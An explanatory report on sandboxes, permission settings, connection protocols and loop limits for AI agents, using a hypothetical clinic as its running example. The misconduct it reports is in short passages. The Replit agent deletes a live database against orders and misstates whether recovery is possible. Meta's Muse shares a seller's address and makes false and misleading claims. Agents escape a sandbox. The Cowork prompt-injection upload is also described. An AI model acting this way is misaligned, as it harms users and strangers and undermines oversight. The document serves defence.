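OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, applies a sandbox to local commands by default. The company's documentation, as it stood in June 2026, separates two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common modes:

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without approval |
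|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files, but not edit them or run commands |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Act with no file or network limits from the sandbox |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local session then proceeds as follows:

1. The user starts Codex in a folder. If the folder is under version control, which keeps a history of changes, Codex recommends `workspace-write` and asks before going beyond it. Otherwise it recommends `read-only`. It may also start in `read-only` until the user says that the folder is trusted.
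2. The model requests a command, and Codex runs it inside limits that the operating system enforces.
3. Edits inside the workspace go ahead. Any program that the command starts, such as a package installer, inherits the same limits.
4. If the command needs to write elsewhere or use the network, Codex asks for approval.

The advice in step 1 is sensible because sandboxed commands can still do damage inside the workspace, and a version history makes much of that damage reversible. Codex keeps the history folder and its own settings folders read-only, so a sandboxed command can't erase the history or loosen its own limits. The workspace is somewhat larger than the project, however, because it includes shared temporary folders such as `/tmp`.

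Turning off approval prompts doesn't turn off the sandbox. With `--ask-for-approval never`, Codex does what it can within the chosen sandbox mode. The option nicknamed `--yolo` removes both the prompts and the sandbox. The risks are very different, so it's important to find out which option a team uses if it "runs Codex without prompts."

Codex turns off network access for commands by default, but it can still search the web. Its default search uses results that OpenAI has already indexed instead of fetching live pages, which reduces exposure to hidden instructions. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

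The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, a container on OpenAI's servers has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can download the software the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. The secrets stay removed even if internet access is enabled. This is a good arrangement, though a malicious package installed during setup would run while the network and the secrets were both available. A careless setup script could also copy a password into a file that the agent reads later.

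The default mode restricts where commands can write. OpenAI describes blocked reads as an additional rule for keeping local secrets unreadable, so local users can't rely on `workspace-write` alone to hide a password file.

### Claude Code's sandbox and the 84 per cent figure

Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026, according to Anthropic. When it is on, shell commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays their connections and checks each destination. New destinations normally need approval. In `bypassPermissions` mode, however, the proxy allows them unless a stricter setting forbids them, so even sandboxed commands can reach most of the internet.

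By default, the sandbox also lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, because it has no built-in list of credentials to protect. In the February exercise, this default would have left the Amazon file readable, and only the network limit could have stopped a command from sending it out.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's file tools, hooks (commands that Claude Code runs at set moments) and local MCP servers (programs that supply extra tools) all run outside it. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop Claude's Read tool. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or the company's separate sandbox program.

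Finally, the sandbox fails open. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, and on Windows itself there is no sandbox at all unless the user works inside a Linux environment. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives administrators these settings to require it:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
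  }
}
```

The second line inside the block stops Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox, and the third prevents retries outside the sandbox. An administrator still has to add rules that block reads of credential folders.

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal usage. It doesn't give the number of users, the period, the kinds of task or a measure of safety to support "safely". Anthropic later added that the sandbox allowed reads, allowed writes inside the workspace and denied network access by default.

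The reduction was relative to a version of Claude Code that asked before most changes and commands, so someone who now starts in auto mode would probably see a smaller one. The figure also measures interruptions, not accidents. Most of the missing prompts presumably concerned actions inside the boundary, which now run without review. That is a good trade if the folder holds a recoverable copy rather than the only one.

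### Application, operating system, container or separate machine

The strength of a boundary depends partly on what enforces it.

| Enforced by | How it limits the agent | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | It checks tool calls or the wording of commands | Another command with the same effect, or a program that the software does not inspect |
| The operating system | It refuses forbidden file and network operations by a process and its children | Processes that start outside the limits, exceptions, access to a more powerful service, or a flaw in the system |
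| A container | It gives the process its own view of files and the network | Shared folders, credentials inside the container, control of the container service, or a flaw in the system underneath |
| A separate machine, physical or virtual | It runs the work under its own operating system | Shared folders, working credentials, open connections, or a flaw in the software that runs a virtual machine |

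The lower rows usually give stronger isolation, but anything the agent needs has to cross the boundary. Anthropic learned this with Cowork, its agent for office work, which ran inside a virtual machine. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's own service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needed that connection to function.

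Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation components in its products have been dependable and that the part that failed was a filter it wrote itself. A boundary can also fail because of timing. Three vulnerabilities reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 exploited code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running a project's configuration.

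Stronger isolation also has drawbacks. Cowork's virtual machine hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. A fault during the machine's startup could also make the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it and kept code execution inside. Containers are easier to start, but OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside one, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials.

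The choice of boundary also depends on the user's skills. Anthropic originally relied on programmers to judge exceptions to Claude Code's limits, but for Cowork it recommends a boundary that is always on, because most office workers can't be expected to interpret shell commands. The clinic's nurse is in the same position, so a boundary that depends on her recognising a dangerous command would offer her little protection.

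### File damage inside and outside the project

A boundary around a project does not protect the project itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports about agents and files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing its impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

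The percentages below are for the 207 reports of harm or attacks and exclude unknown values. Agents damaged files by writing to them in 44 per cent of cases, deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm reached beyond the project in 42 per cent. In the other 58 per cent it apparently stayed inside the project, where a sandbox such as Codex's lets the agent write freely. Some or all of the loss was permanent in 40 per cent, and recovery was easy in 31 per cent.

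The study also shows how the agent's own software fails as a boundary. In 77 of the 290 reports, restrictions on built-in tools did not apply to shell commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with one tool could read it with a command. Another 41 involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left files inside them unprotected. These figures don't give a rate of damage per session, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

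Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk and holds every change in a separate area. The agent sees the files as though the changes were real, but the originals stay unchanged until a person accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can pause an access that no rule already allows or denies and prompt the user for approval, naming the file. If the user doesn't answer in time, it denies access. The agent cannot approve its own requests or make its changes final.

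The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of them, and in the other it became suspicious and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS held them so the user could still reject them. In one of these, Claude saw that a script had deleted the source folder and assumed this was part of deployment. A user who accepted the final list of changes without reading it would have lost the folder.

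In all 11 tasks, Codex's sandbox blocked the command, and Codex then asked the user. Zhong and colleagues did not count this as a success because the request showed the command but not its hidden effect.

On 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded in 98 per cent without YoloFS and 99 per cent with it, while average interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex, with an ordinary sandbox, succeeded in all of them and also averaged 0.4 interruptions. The case for YoloFS therefore rests on its ability to undo damage inside the boundary, and the evidence for this comes from its own designers' tests on 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines. YoloFS also runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it could not take back an email or restore a remote database.

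### Agentao's separation of proposal and authorisation

Actions beyond the file system need a check on the tool call itself. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a program that runs an agent inside another application, which they call the host. The model can only propose an action, by naming a tool and its inputs. Agentao then decides under the host's rules whether to allow the call, ask a person or deny it. It rejects malformed calls and goes through the rest in this order:

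1. It denies actions that are always forbidden.
2. In read-only mode, it denies every tool not marked as read-only.
3. It denies anything ruled out for this particular run.
4. It applies the first matching rule set by the user or host.
5. If there is none, it applies the first matching rule for the current mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks a person when the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

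The last step of this procedure can let an ambiguous case through, although Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative and write that ambiguous cases fail closed. If a developer adds a tool, forgets to mark it as needing confirmation and writes no rule that covers it, the tool runs in any mode except read-only. Anyone who adopts the design should add a final rule that denies anything the earlier rules miss.

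One of their examples has a second weakness. The host formally decides whether the agent can send a reply to a customer, but it allows the call if the confidence value is at least 0.9, and the model supplies that value along with the other inputs. For the separation to mean much, the host has to rely on facts it can check itself, such as the recipient's address or the total of an order.

Agentao also records each decision before the tool runs. When it denies a call, it tells the model not to try another way of doing the same thing. This instruction is useful, but the model could ignore it. The paper illustrates the design with three worked cases, but reports no quantitative evaluation and claims no formal guarantee of safety. Agentao assumes that the operating system and the host application work correctly, so it can complement a sandbox but can't replace one.

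### Would a local boundary have saved the Replit database?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code on the company's servers. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no further changes. It then said a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He said Replit would separate development and production databases.

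Lemkin's order to stop was only an instruction in the prompt. Restricting the agent to certain folders would not have helped either, because a program can delete records through a database connection without touching a file in the project. Cutting off the network might have worked, but developers usually need a database to test an application against, so some connection would probably have stayed open.

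Withholding the production credential would very likely have prevented the deletion. The agent could then have destroyed only a development database, a minor loss if it held test records. Masad's remedy follows the same logic. Some doubt remains because the public statements don't establish exactly how the agent got access to the live database.

An agent needs access to a live database to change it, and once it has that access, a local boundary no longer protects the database. Backups that the agent can't delete then matter a great deal. As Lemkin found, users can't rely much on what the agent says about whether recovery is possible.

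### The clinic's boundary

The clinic's assistant needs much less access than Lemkin's agent did. The manager creates a separate account for it on the office computer, with no browser profile, saved passwords or shared drives. Each morning, a small separate program copies the stock list into a folder that the assistant can read but not change. The program leaves out the column of patient names, so they never reach the assistant or the vendor's model.

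The assistant can write to a second folder, which holds the draft orders. To place an order, a nurse opens the draft, checks it and signs in to the supplier's website from her own account. The assistant's account contains no supplier credentials.

In the format that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes for Codex, which was still in beta in June 2026, the boundary would look roughly like this:

```toml
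default_permissions = "clinic-orders"

[permissions.clinic-orders.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"/srv/assistant/stock" = "read"
"/srv/assistant/drafts" = "write"

[permissions.clinic-orders.network]
enabled = false
```

The `:minimal` entry lets commands read the system files that common tools need. However, if an older `sandbox_mode` line remains in any active settings file, Codex uses the older settings and ignores this profile. The manager could then check the strict file and find nothing wrong with it while the assistant runs under different limits.

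The arrangement has some drawbacks. The morning copy goes out of date when a nurse takes the last box of gloves at noon. The assistant can delete its own drafts, so the manager keeps a daily copy of that folder where the assistant can't reach it. The boundary also doesn't prevent the assistant from drafting an order for 400 boxes instead of 40, so the nurse has to catch the mistake before she orders.

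## Requiring explicit configuration for outside connections

Inside that boundary, the assistant can draft an order but can't send it, so the nurse retypes every line into the supplier's website. The manager wants the assistant to save its drafts directly to that site. This would be the clinic's first external collaboration, meaning an exchange between the agent and a service, agent or person outside the local workspace. The assistant has no such exchanges by default, so someone has to configure each one. How much they need to specify depends on what the exchange could bring in, send out or trigger.

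### Four kinds of external collaboration

Fetching data can bring in hidden instructions and leak data, even though it looks like the most harmless kind of connection. When the assistant opens a supplier's price page, it changes nothing at the other end, but the text of the page goes to the model, including any instructions hidden in it. Data can also leave, because a web address can contain it. If the assistant puts a line of the stock list into a search address, whoever runs that site receives the line.

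Calling an outside tool means asking a program on someone else's computer to do something, such as check a delivery date or save an order. The call has to send its inputs outside the clinic, and it may change something on the other computer. The tool's description can also contain instructions, which the model reads before making the first call.

When the assistant works with another agent, that agent can also ask questions. A supplier's sales agent might ask for current stock levels, then last year's orders, then the name of whoever controls the budget, giving a plausible reason each time. The clinic can't see what the sales agent does with the answers, or whether it passes them to another agent the clinic has never heard of.

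When an agent contacts people or publishes something, it affects people who never agreed to deal with an agent. A sales representative who receives an email from a clinic's assistant may set stock aside or drive over with samples. If the email was a mistake, the clinic can apologise, but it can't give back the time the representative spent.

### Why one internet switch is too coarse

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to look up the price of gloves once, on one site, and turns on a setting called "allow internet" so that it can. The assistant can now also read any other page on the web, upload the stock list to any address, fill in any supplier's order form and post on a public forum.

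A list of destinations is a large improvement. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's network policy for its own employees' use of Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample configuration allows Microsoft's login address and everything under openai.com. It blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and limits web searches to pages that OpenAI has already stored. These settings are in a requirements file that employees can't override.

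The blocked list would give little protection by itself, since an agent could post text on many other sites. Most of the protection comes from the rule for unfamiliar destinations, and the blocked list is useful mainly for sites that a hurried employee might otherwise approve. OpenAI also lets a second model approve some requests that cross the sandbox's boundary, so a person hasn't always reviewed an approved request. The company monitors how often the policy blocks or prompts but gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how much the policy interrupts people.

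Even a short list of permitted destinations can be too coarse. In the Cowork attack, the upload went to a permitted destination, but to the attacker's account there. A filter that accepted only the user's own credential would probably have stopped it.

The environment also has to enforce the "off" setting, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's test agents had exchanged unapproved messages with one another. Enforcement can also fail. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) recounts that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internet. If agents do escape, withholding credentials still limits the damage.

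### Consent in the Model Context Protocol

Many products make outside connections through one of two shared protocols. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects independent agents to each other.

In MCP, the host is the application that the person uses. It contains one client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. If the clinic's supplier ran an MCP server with a tool called `create_draft`, the model would generate a request for that tool, the client would send the request to the server, and the host would add the server's reply to the model's next input.

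A product could apparently conform to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without ever asking its user anything. The protocol's overview, in the draft that preceded the July 2026 release, says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must understand and agree to all data access. But under MCP's rules such words are binding only when they are in capitals, and these are in lower case. On consent, the overview uses capitals only to say that implementers SHOULD build it into their applications, and it notes that the protocol can't enforce the principles.

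Authorisation, by which a server establishes what a caller may do, is optional too. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure for servers that clients reach over the web:

1. The client calls the server, which refuses and names the scopes (permissions such as `files:read`) that the request needs.
2. The user signs in with a separate authorisation server and approves the request.
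3. The client receives a token, a piece of text that proves the approval, and includes it in every request to that MCP server.
4. If a later request needs more scopes, the server refuses it and names them, and the client can ask for a new token.

Each token works with only one MCP server, and servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. A token for the supplier's server would not work at the clinic's bank. Tabata (2026) adds in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July release reinforces a similar rule that ties the client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them.

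The procedure is less good at keeping a connection narrow. In step 4, the client asks for its old scopes together with the new ones. The clinic's connection might start with permission to save drafts, gain permission to read past orders in the second week and to submit orders in the third, and keep all three. The user approves each addition but may not consider what the permissions allow together. If the server names no scopes in step 1, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to be minimal, but the server's operators write it.

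A short-lived access token doesn't guarantee the clinic a short-lived connection. Some authorisation servers also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Tabata points out that this suits agents whose work continues long after the user has left.

MCP servers that run on the user's computer normally skip this procedure and take their credentials from the environment they start in. If the supplier offered its catalogue as a program to install on the office computer, neither the sign-in nor a sandbox that covers only shell commands, like Claude Code's, would restrict that program.

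### Agent2Agent and the meaning of an approval

A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, describes A2A in terms of four objects. An agent card is a file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to log in. A message carries text, files or data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status, and an artifact is whatever the task produces.

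The clinic's assistant could read the card of a supplier's sales agent and send it a message asking for 40 boxes of gloves. The sales agent would open a task and eventually return a quotation as the artifact. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* covers logging in much more fully than what a caller may do afterward, as a comparison with MCP shows.

| Question | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Does the caller have to prove its identity? | Only where the implementer supports authorisation | Yes, on every request, by whatever method the receiving agent has declared |
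| Who decides what the caller may do? | The server names scopes and the user approves them | The implementer decides |
| Does a request name the action? | Yes, by the name of the tool | No, the receiving agent infers it from the message |
| How long does an approval last? | Until the token expires, unless the client can renew it | The implementer decides |
| Does a person have to consent? | The specification recommends it | An agent can pause and ask, but the implementer decides when |

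AGNTCY, which builds identity software for agents and so has an interest in the problem, points out that a policy program at an A2A connection has no named operation to check. If the assistant writes "we need 40 boxes by Friday", the supplier's agent could treat this as a request for a price or as an order. The clinic can allow `create_draft` and block `submit_order` at an MCP server, but it can't apply the same rule to a message like this. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do, because otherwise a caller could claim permissions it didn't have.

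If the supplier's agent needs permission to charge the clinic's account, it can mark the task as waiting for authorisation, and the request can pass back through a chain of agents until it reaches a person. A2A also doesn't define whether the manager's approval covers one order or all later ones, when it expires, or how the manager can withdraw it. The working draft that AGNTCY quotes forbids agents from treating the pause itself as permission or assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task, but the clinic and the supplier have to agree on the rest. The approval should go straight to the agent that asked for it, because a credential that travels along the chain is exposed to every agent on the way.

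*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that use the card itself. In one, someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions for the model that reads them. A digital signature protects against alteration, but signing is optional, and even if the signature is valid, the clinic must still decide whether to deal with the organisation that signed the card. Ghumare also notes that there is no standard registry of agents, so for a small organisation the safest source of a card's address is probably a contract or a telephone call.

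### What a complete opt-in names

Since neither protocol fills these gaps, the people who deploy the agent have to do so. A complete opt-in has six entries:

- The counterparty is the particular service, agent or person at the other end, with an address that the owner has checked.
- The permitted actions are named operations, and everything else is refused.
- The data that may leave is a list of fields, because "nothing confidential" is a rule that a program can't check.
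- The credential is the one key the connection may use, and it should be unable to do more than the permitted actions.
- The expiry is a date after which the connection stops unless someone renews it.
- The owner is the person who answers for the connection, learns of refusals and decides on renewal.

AGNTCY has sketched a comparable record for A2A tasks. Its example lists the person the agents are acting for, the chain of agents, the task, the permitted action, the target and an expiry time. The sketch has no entry for the data the agents may send out, and AGNTCY's identity service doesn't issue such records yet.

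Products tend to cover some of the six. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes two levels of approval in its programming agent. The user must approve every MCP connection, and each tool call then needs its own approval before it runs. Approving the supplier's server would therefore not approve `submit_order`. Cursor's own tools contact only GitHub, web search providers and links that they retrieve directly, and agents can't make arbitrary network requests by default. Link retrieval could still allow connections to many outside sites if the agent, rather than the user, chooses the link.

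A user who tires of the prompts can list particular tools for Cursor to run without asking. This is reasonable for a tool whose inputs can't contain anything sensitive, but riskier for one with a free-text field, because the user approves the tool once and the model writes new text each time.

### One supplier for 30 days

The clinic's manager decides to let the assistant save drafts with one supplier for 30 days. The supplier's system keeps a draft on the clinic's account until a person signs in and submits it. The manager writes this record:

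```toml
[connection.glove-supplier]
counterparty = "https://orders.supplier-a.example"
actions      = ["create_draft", "read_draft"]
data_out     = ["product_code", "quantity", "delivery_date"]
credential   = "supplier-a-drafts-only"
starts       = "2026-12-01T00:00"
expires      = "2026-12-31T00:00"
owner        = "practice manager"
```

A small program called a gateway enforces the record. It runs under its own account, holds the credential and has the only connection to the supplier, so the assistant's commands still have no network access. When the assistant requests `create_draft`, the gateway checks the request against the record and builds a new message from the three permitted fields. It doesn't forward any free text from the model.

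| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft for 40 boxes of gloves on 3 December | Passes | Every entry matches |
| Read the price of that draft the next day | Passes | `read_draft` is a permitted action |
| Save a draft for 400 boxes | Passes | The record has no limit on quantity |
| Save a draft with a note that names a patient | Fails | The record permits no notes |
| Submit the draft as an order | Fails | The action isn't listed, and the supplier would also reject the credential |
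| Save the draft with a cheaper supplier | Fails | The counterparty is different |
| Send stock levels to the supplier's agent, which has offered to forecast demand | Fails | Neither the action nor the data is listed |
| Save a draft with an account key found in a downloaded price list | Fails | The credential is different |
| Save a draft for 20 boxes on 31 December | Fails | The record has expired |

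Like the local boundary, the record lets the mistaken draft for 400 boxes through. The manager could add a maximum quantity. Without one, the nurse still has to catch the error when she signs in to submit the order, which she no longer has to retype.

The "no patient data" rule holds here because the three fields have fixed formats. The product code must appear in the supplier's catalogue, the quantity must be a whole number and the date must be valid. If the manager had asked the model to leave out patients' names, the rule would have depended on the model recognising each one. An order for an unusual item may still reveal what condition the clinic is treating, but the supplier would learn the same thing if the nurse placed the order.

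The gateway can also limit what comes back by passing on only the draft's number, the price and whether the item is in stock. This leaves very little room for hidden instructions. But the assistant also never sees a message such as "this glove has been recalled", so the gateway should send the supplier's notices to the manager.

### The address that Muse gave to buyers

In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, a buyer identified as Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, agreed on a price and received an address. Hours later, he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. The reply was "yep I'm here!", but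 nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes.

Robb knew nothing about this. At first, he said that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. Muse seemed to confirm this when it wrote, "I never asked for consent."

Muse's confession was misleading. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Robb corrected his account after a Meta executive, David Singleton, became involved. Muse had prepared a message template that included the address. Robb expected it to check with him before sending the message to anyone, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and the message then went to "everyone that gave me an offer".

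It would be easy to conclude that Robb should have read more carefully. But "always" can mean for this buyer, for this item or for every future sale, and he had no reason to think that a template for a listing was also a decision about who would learn where he lived. A prompt with the entries of a complete opt-in would have looked more like this:

> Muse will send your home address, 14 Example Road, Flat 3, to every person who makes an offer on the keyboard. You will not see the messages before they go out.
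>
> - Ask me about each buyer (recommended)
> - Send it to this buyer only
> - Send it to everyone who makes an offer, until the keyboard is sold or 7 days have passed

This wording names the recipients, shows the actual data and limits how long the permission lasts. Muse would also have needed separate permission to accept a price, agree on a time and tell a buyer that Robb was at home. His correction concerned the address and doesn't show that he had agreed to the rest. Muse couldn't know whether he was at home. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes a message in which Muse wrote that it should probably stop its automatic replies from making claims it couldn't verify.

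The buyer, Usman, never agreed to deal with an agent. According to Bot Mutiny, he thought throughout that he was writing to Robb. If the messages had been marked as automatic, he might have asked a person to confirm before driving across town with his family. An agent that contacts strangers should identify itself by default, because they have no settings page where they can turn the agent off.

Revoking the permission afterwards would have stopped further messages, but everyone who had made an offer already had the address. The same problem applies to data the agent itself receives. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Los Angeles Times that an agent given access to a credit card can take in the card's whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

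### When explicit configuration gets in the way

Requiring six entries for every connection could make an agent much less useful. One aim of the A2A Protocol is to let agents find one another dynamically, which isn't possible if a manager has to write a record for each counterparty first. If the clinic wanted to compare prices from 25 suppliers, the manager would have to write 25 records, and the nurse could probably have called the five most likely ones in the same time. The objection is strongest when the benefit comes from dealing with someone the clinic didn't already know about.

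An opt-in can be broad in some entries. To compare prices, the manager could let the assistant search a stored index of the web, as OpenAI does for Codex, and allow only product names to leave the clinic. The assistant could read pages from a very wide range of sites but do nothing else, and it would contact none of them directly. Once it found a promising supplier, the manager could write a narrow record for the drafts.

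An agent with limited access may also be more useful than people expect. The Engadget writer gave Muse access to only two accounts outside Meta, for restaurant bookings and music, and was still fairly impressed by the price trackers, recipe book and work dashboard it produced. That is one person's experience over a few weeks, with tasks that needed little private data.

For organisations with many users, the more important answer is to review connections in advance. The Model Context Protocol has an extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets companies control access centrally. According to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), it appeared in June 2026 and lets the company's login system grant access to every approved server when an employee signs in. Employees get working connections without configuring anything, and servers that nobody has reviewed stay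 off.

The obvious drawback is the reviewer's time. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper review takes three hours, while an employee needs 15 minutes to configure a connection alone. The review saves time overall only if more than 12 employees use the connection. A hospital would easily exceed that number, but a clinic with four staff would spend three hours to save one. The review may still be worth it for the clinic, because a specialist is likely to notice things that a nurse with 15 minutes would miss.

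Central approval also means that a mistake affects more people. If the reviewer approves a server that requests too much access, every employee gets that connection, including those who have no use for it. A server can also change after the review, for instance when its operator adds a tool or rewrites a description that the model reads. The approval should therefore cover a particular version and a list of tools, and it should lapse when either changes.

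A small clinic would probably rely on a catalogue of connections that the assistant's vendor has reviewed. The vendor can check that an address belongs to the supplier and that `create_draft` doesn't place orders, but it can't know that the clinic's stock list has a column with patients' names, or who at the clinic should hear about a refusal. So the catalogue can fill in the counterparty and the actions, but the manager should choose the data, the credential, the expiry and the owner.

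## Choosing a bounded workflow and setting its limits

The clinic's gateway would accept a draft for 40 boxes of gloves, and then the same draft another 300 times before the connection record expired, because neither that record nor the local boundary limits how often the assistant repeats a permitted action. How hard it is to set such a limit depends on how much of the sequence the model controls.

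### Fixed workflows, bounded loops and open loops

In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the steps and their order in advance, and the model carries out some of them. If the program calls the model once for each item on a list, anyone can calculate the number of calls before it starts.

In an open loop, the agent continues until the model produces a final answer. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the Python version of its agent framework, gives the usual rule that an output is final if it is text of the expected type and contains no tool calls. Under that rule alone, the loop would continue for as long as the model requested tools, so OpenAI adds a maximum number of turns.

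Such a maximum turns an open loop into a bounded one if it is an effective bound, meaning that it covers the whole repeated path and doesn't depend on the model's output. A limit of 12 model calls is effective if the counter includes every call in the cycle and nothing resets it. The rule "Stop when the order is complete" is not an effective bound if the model decides what counts as complete. Google's *Class LoopAgent* describes a component that repeats its work until a sub-agent signals that it should end, or until it reaches a maximum number of rounds, "if specified". The loop is open if the developer doesn't specify a maximum.

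Whoever deploys an agent should start from the fixed workflow and loosen it only where the task requires. Four questions help:

- Can someone write down the steps before seeing the data? If so, a fixed workflow will do.
- If the number of steps depends on what the agent finds, can someone name a generous maximum? A bounded loop then fits.
- Can a program check the result? A loop can then end on a fact, such as a product code that exists in the catalogue, and not on the model's opinion.
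- What would a hundred repetitions leave behind? A step that creates a draft or sends a message belongs outside the loop, where the program runs it once.

Applied to the clinic, they give the following choices:

| Task | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the items below their minimum level | Fixed, without a model | It is arithmetic |
| Match a badly typed item name to a product code | Fixed, one model call per item | A program can check the code against the catalogue |
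| Find a substitute for an unavailable product | Loop with at most eight model calls | The number of lookups depends on what is available |
| Save the draft order | Fixed, once per order | A repeat would create a duplicate |
| "Keep our supplies in order" | None until someone splits it into tasks like those above | Nothing marks the end |

Hardly any task needs an open loop. Even a service that monitors the clinic's stock for years can be a short bounded run that a scheduler starts each morning. Fixed workflows break more easily than agents do. If someone renames a column in the stock list, a fixed program stops, while an agent might work out what happened. A person can fix this if it happens once a year, but if it happens every week, the clinic has a reason to put that step in a bounded loop.

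### Testing whether a bound covers the loop

A developer can create a loop with no effective limit without noticing, because the cycle may run through several files or through a framework (a library of ready-made parts for agents). In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such loops with IAL-Scan, a program they wrote to examine an agent's source code without running it. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path leads from the result of a step back to the same step. The loop is called infinite because nothing guarantees that it will end, though it may usually finish after two rounds.

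IAL-Scan works in six steps:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, additions to the stored history, exits and limits. It has rules for eight frameworks, which use different names for these things.
2. It builds a graph of how these elements lead to one another and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps a cycle if a run of the agent can reach it and if it contains a costly action or makes the history grow. It drops ordinary cycles, such as fetching a long list page by page.
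4. It works out what decides whether the cycle continues, for instance a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
5. It checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to a part of the program that contains the whole cycle.
6. A language model reviews the remaining candidates and discards those it judges harmless.

Step 5 is the hardest. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts an order, a second model criticises it, and the assistant starts again until the second model approves the draft. A limit of ten turns on the assistant ends each attempt but doesn't cap the number of attempts. Hou and colleagues give a similar example and count a limit only if it applies to the outer cycle of drafting and criticism.

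The test accepts a framework's default limit or one that depends on the configuration, so a loop that passes could still make several hundred model calls before it ends.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories from GitHub. Each had at least one star, used one of the eight frameworks and contained an application rather than a tutorial or a framework. The first five steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model's review reduced these to 74 reports. Two researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. In the other six reports, the loops were real but had limits that IAL-Scan had missed, such as a counter outside the loop body.

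| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls, without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents, without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier step, without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

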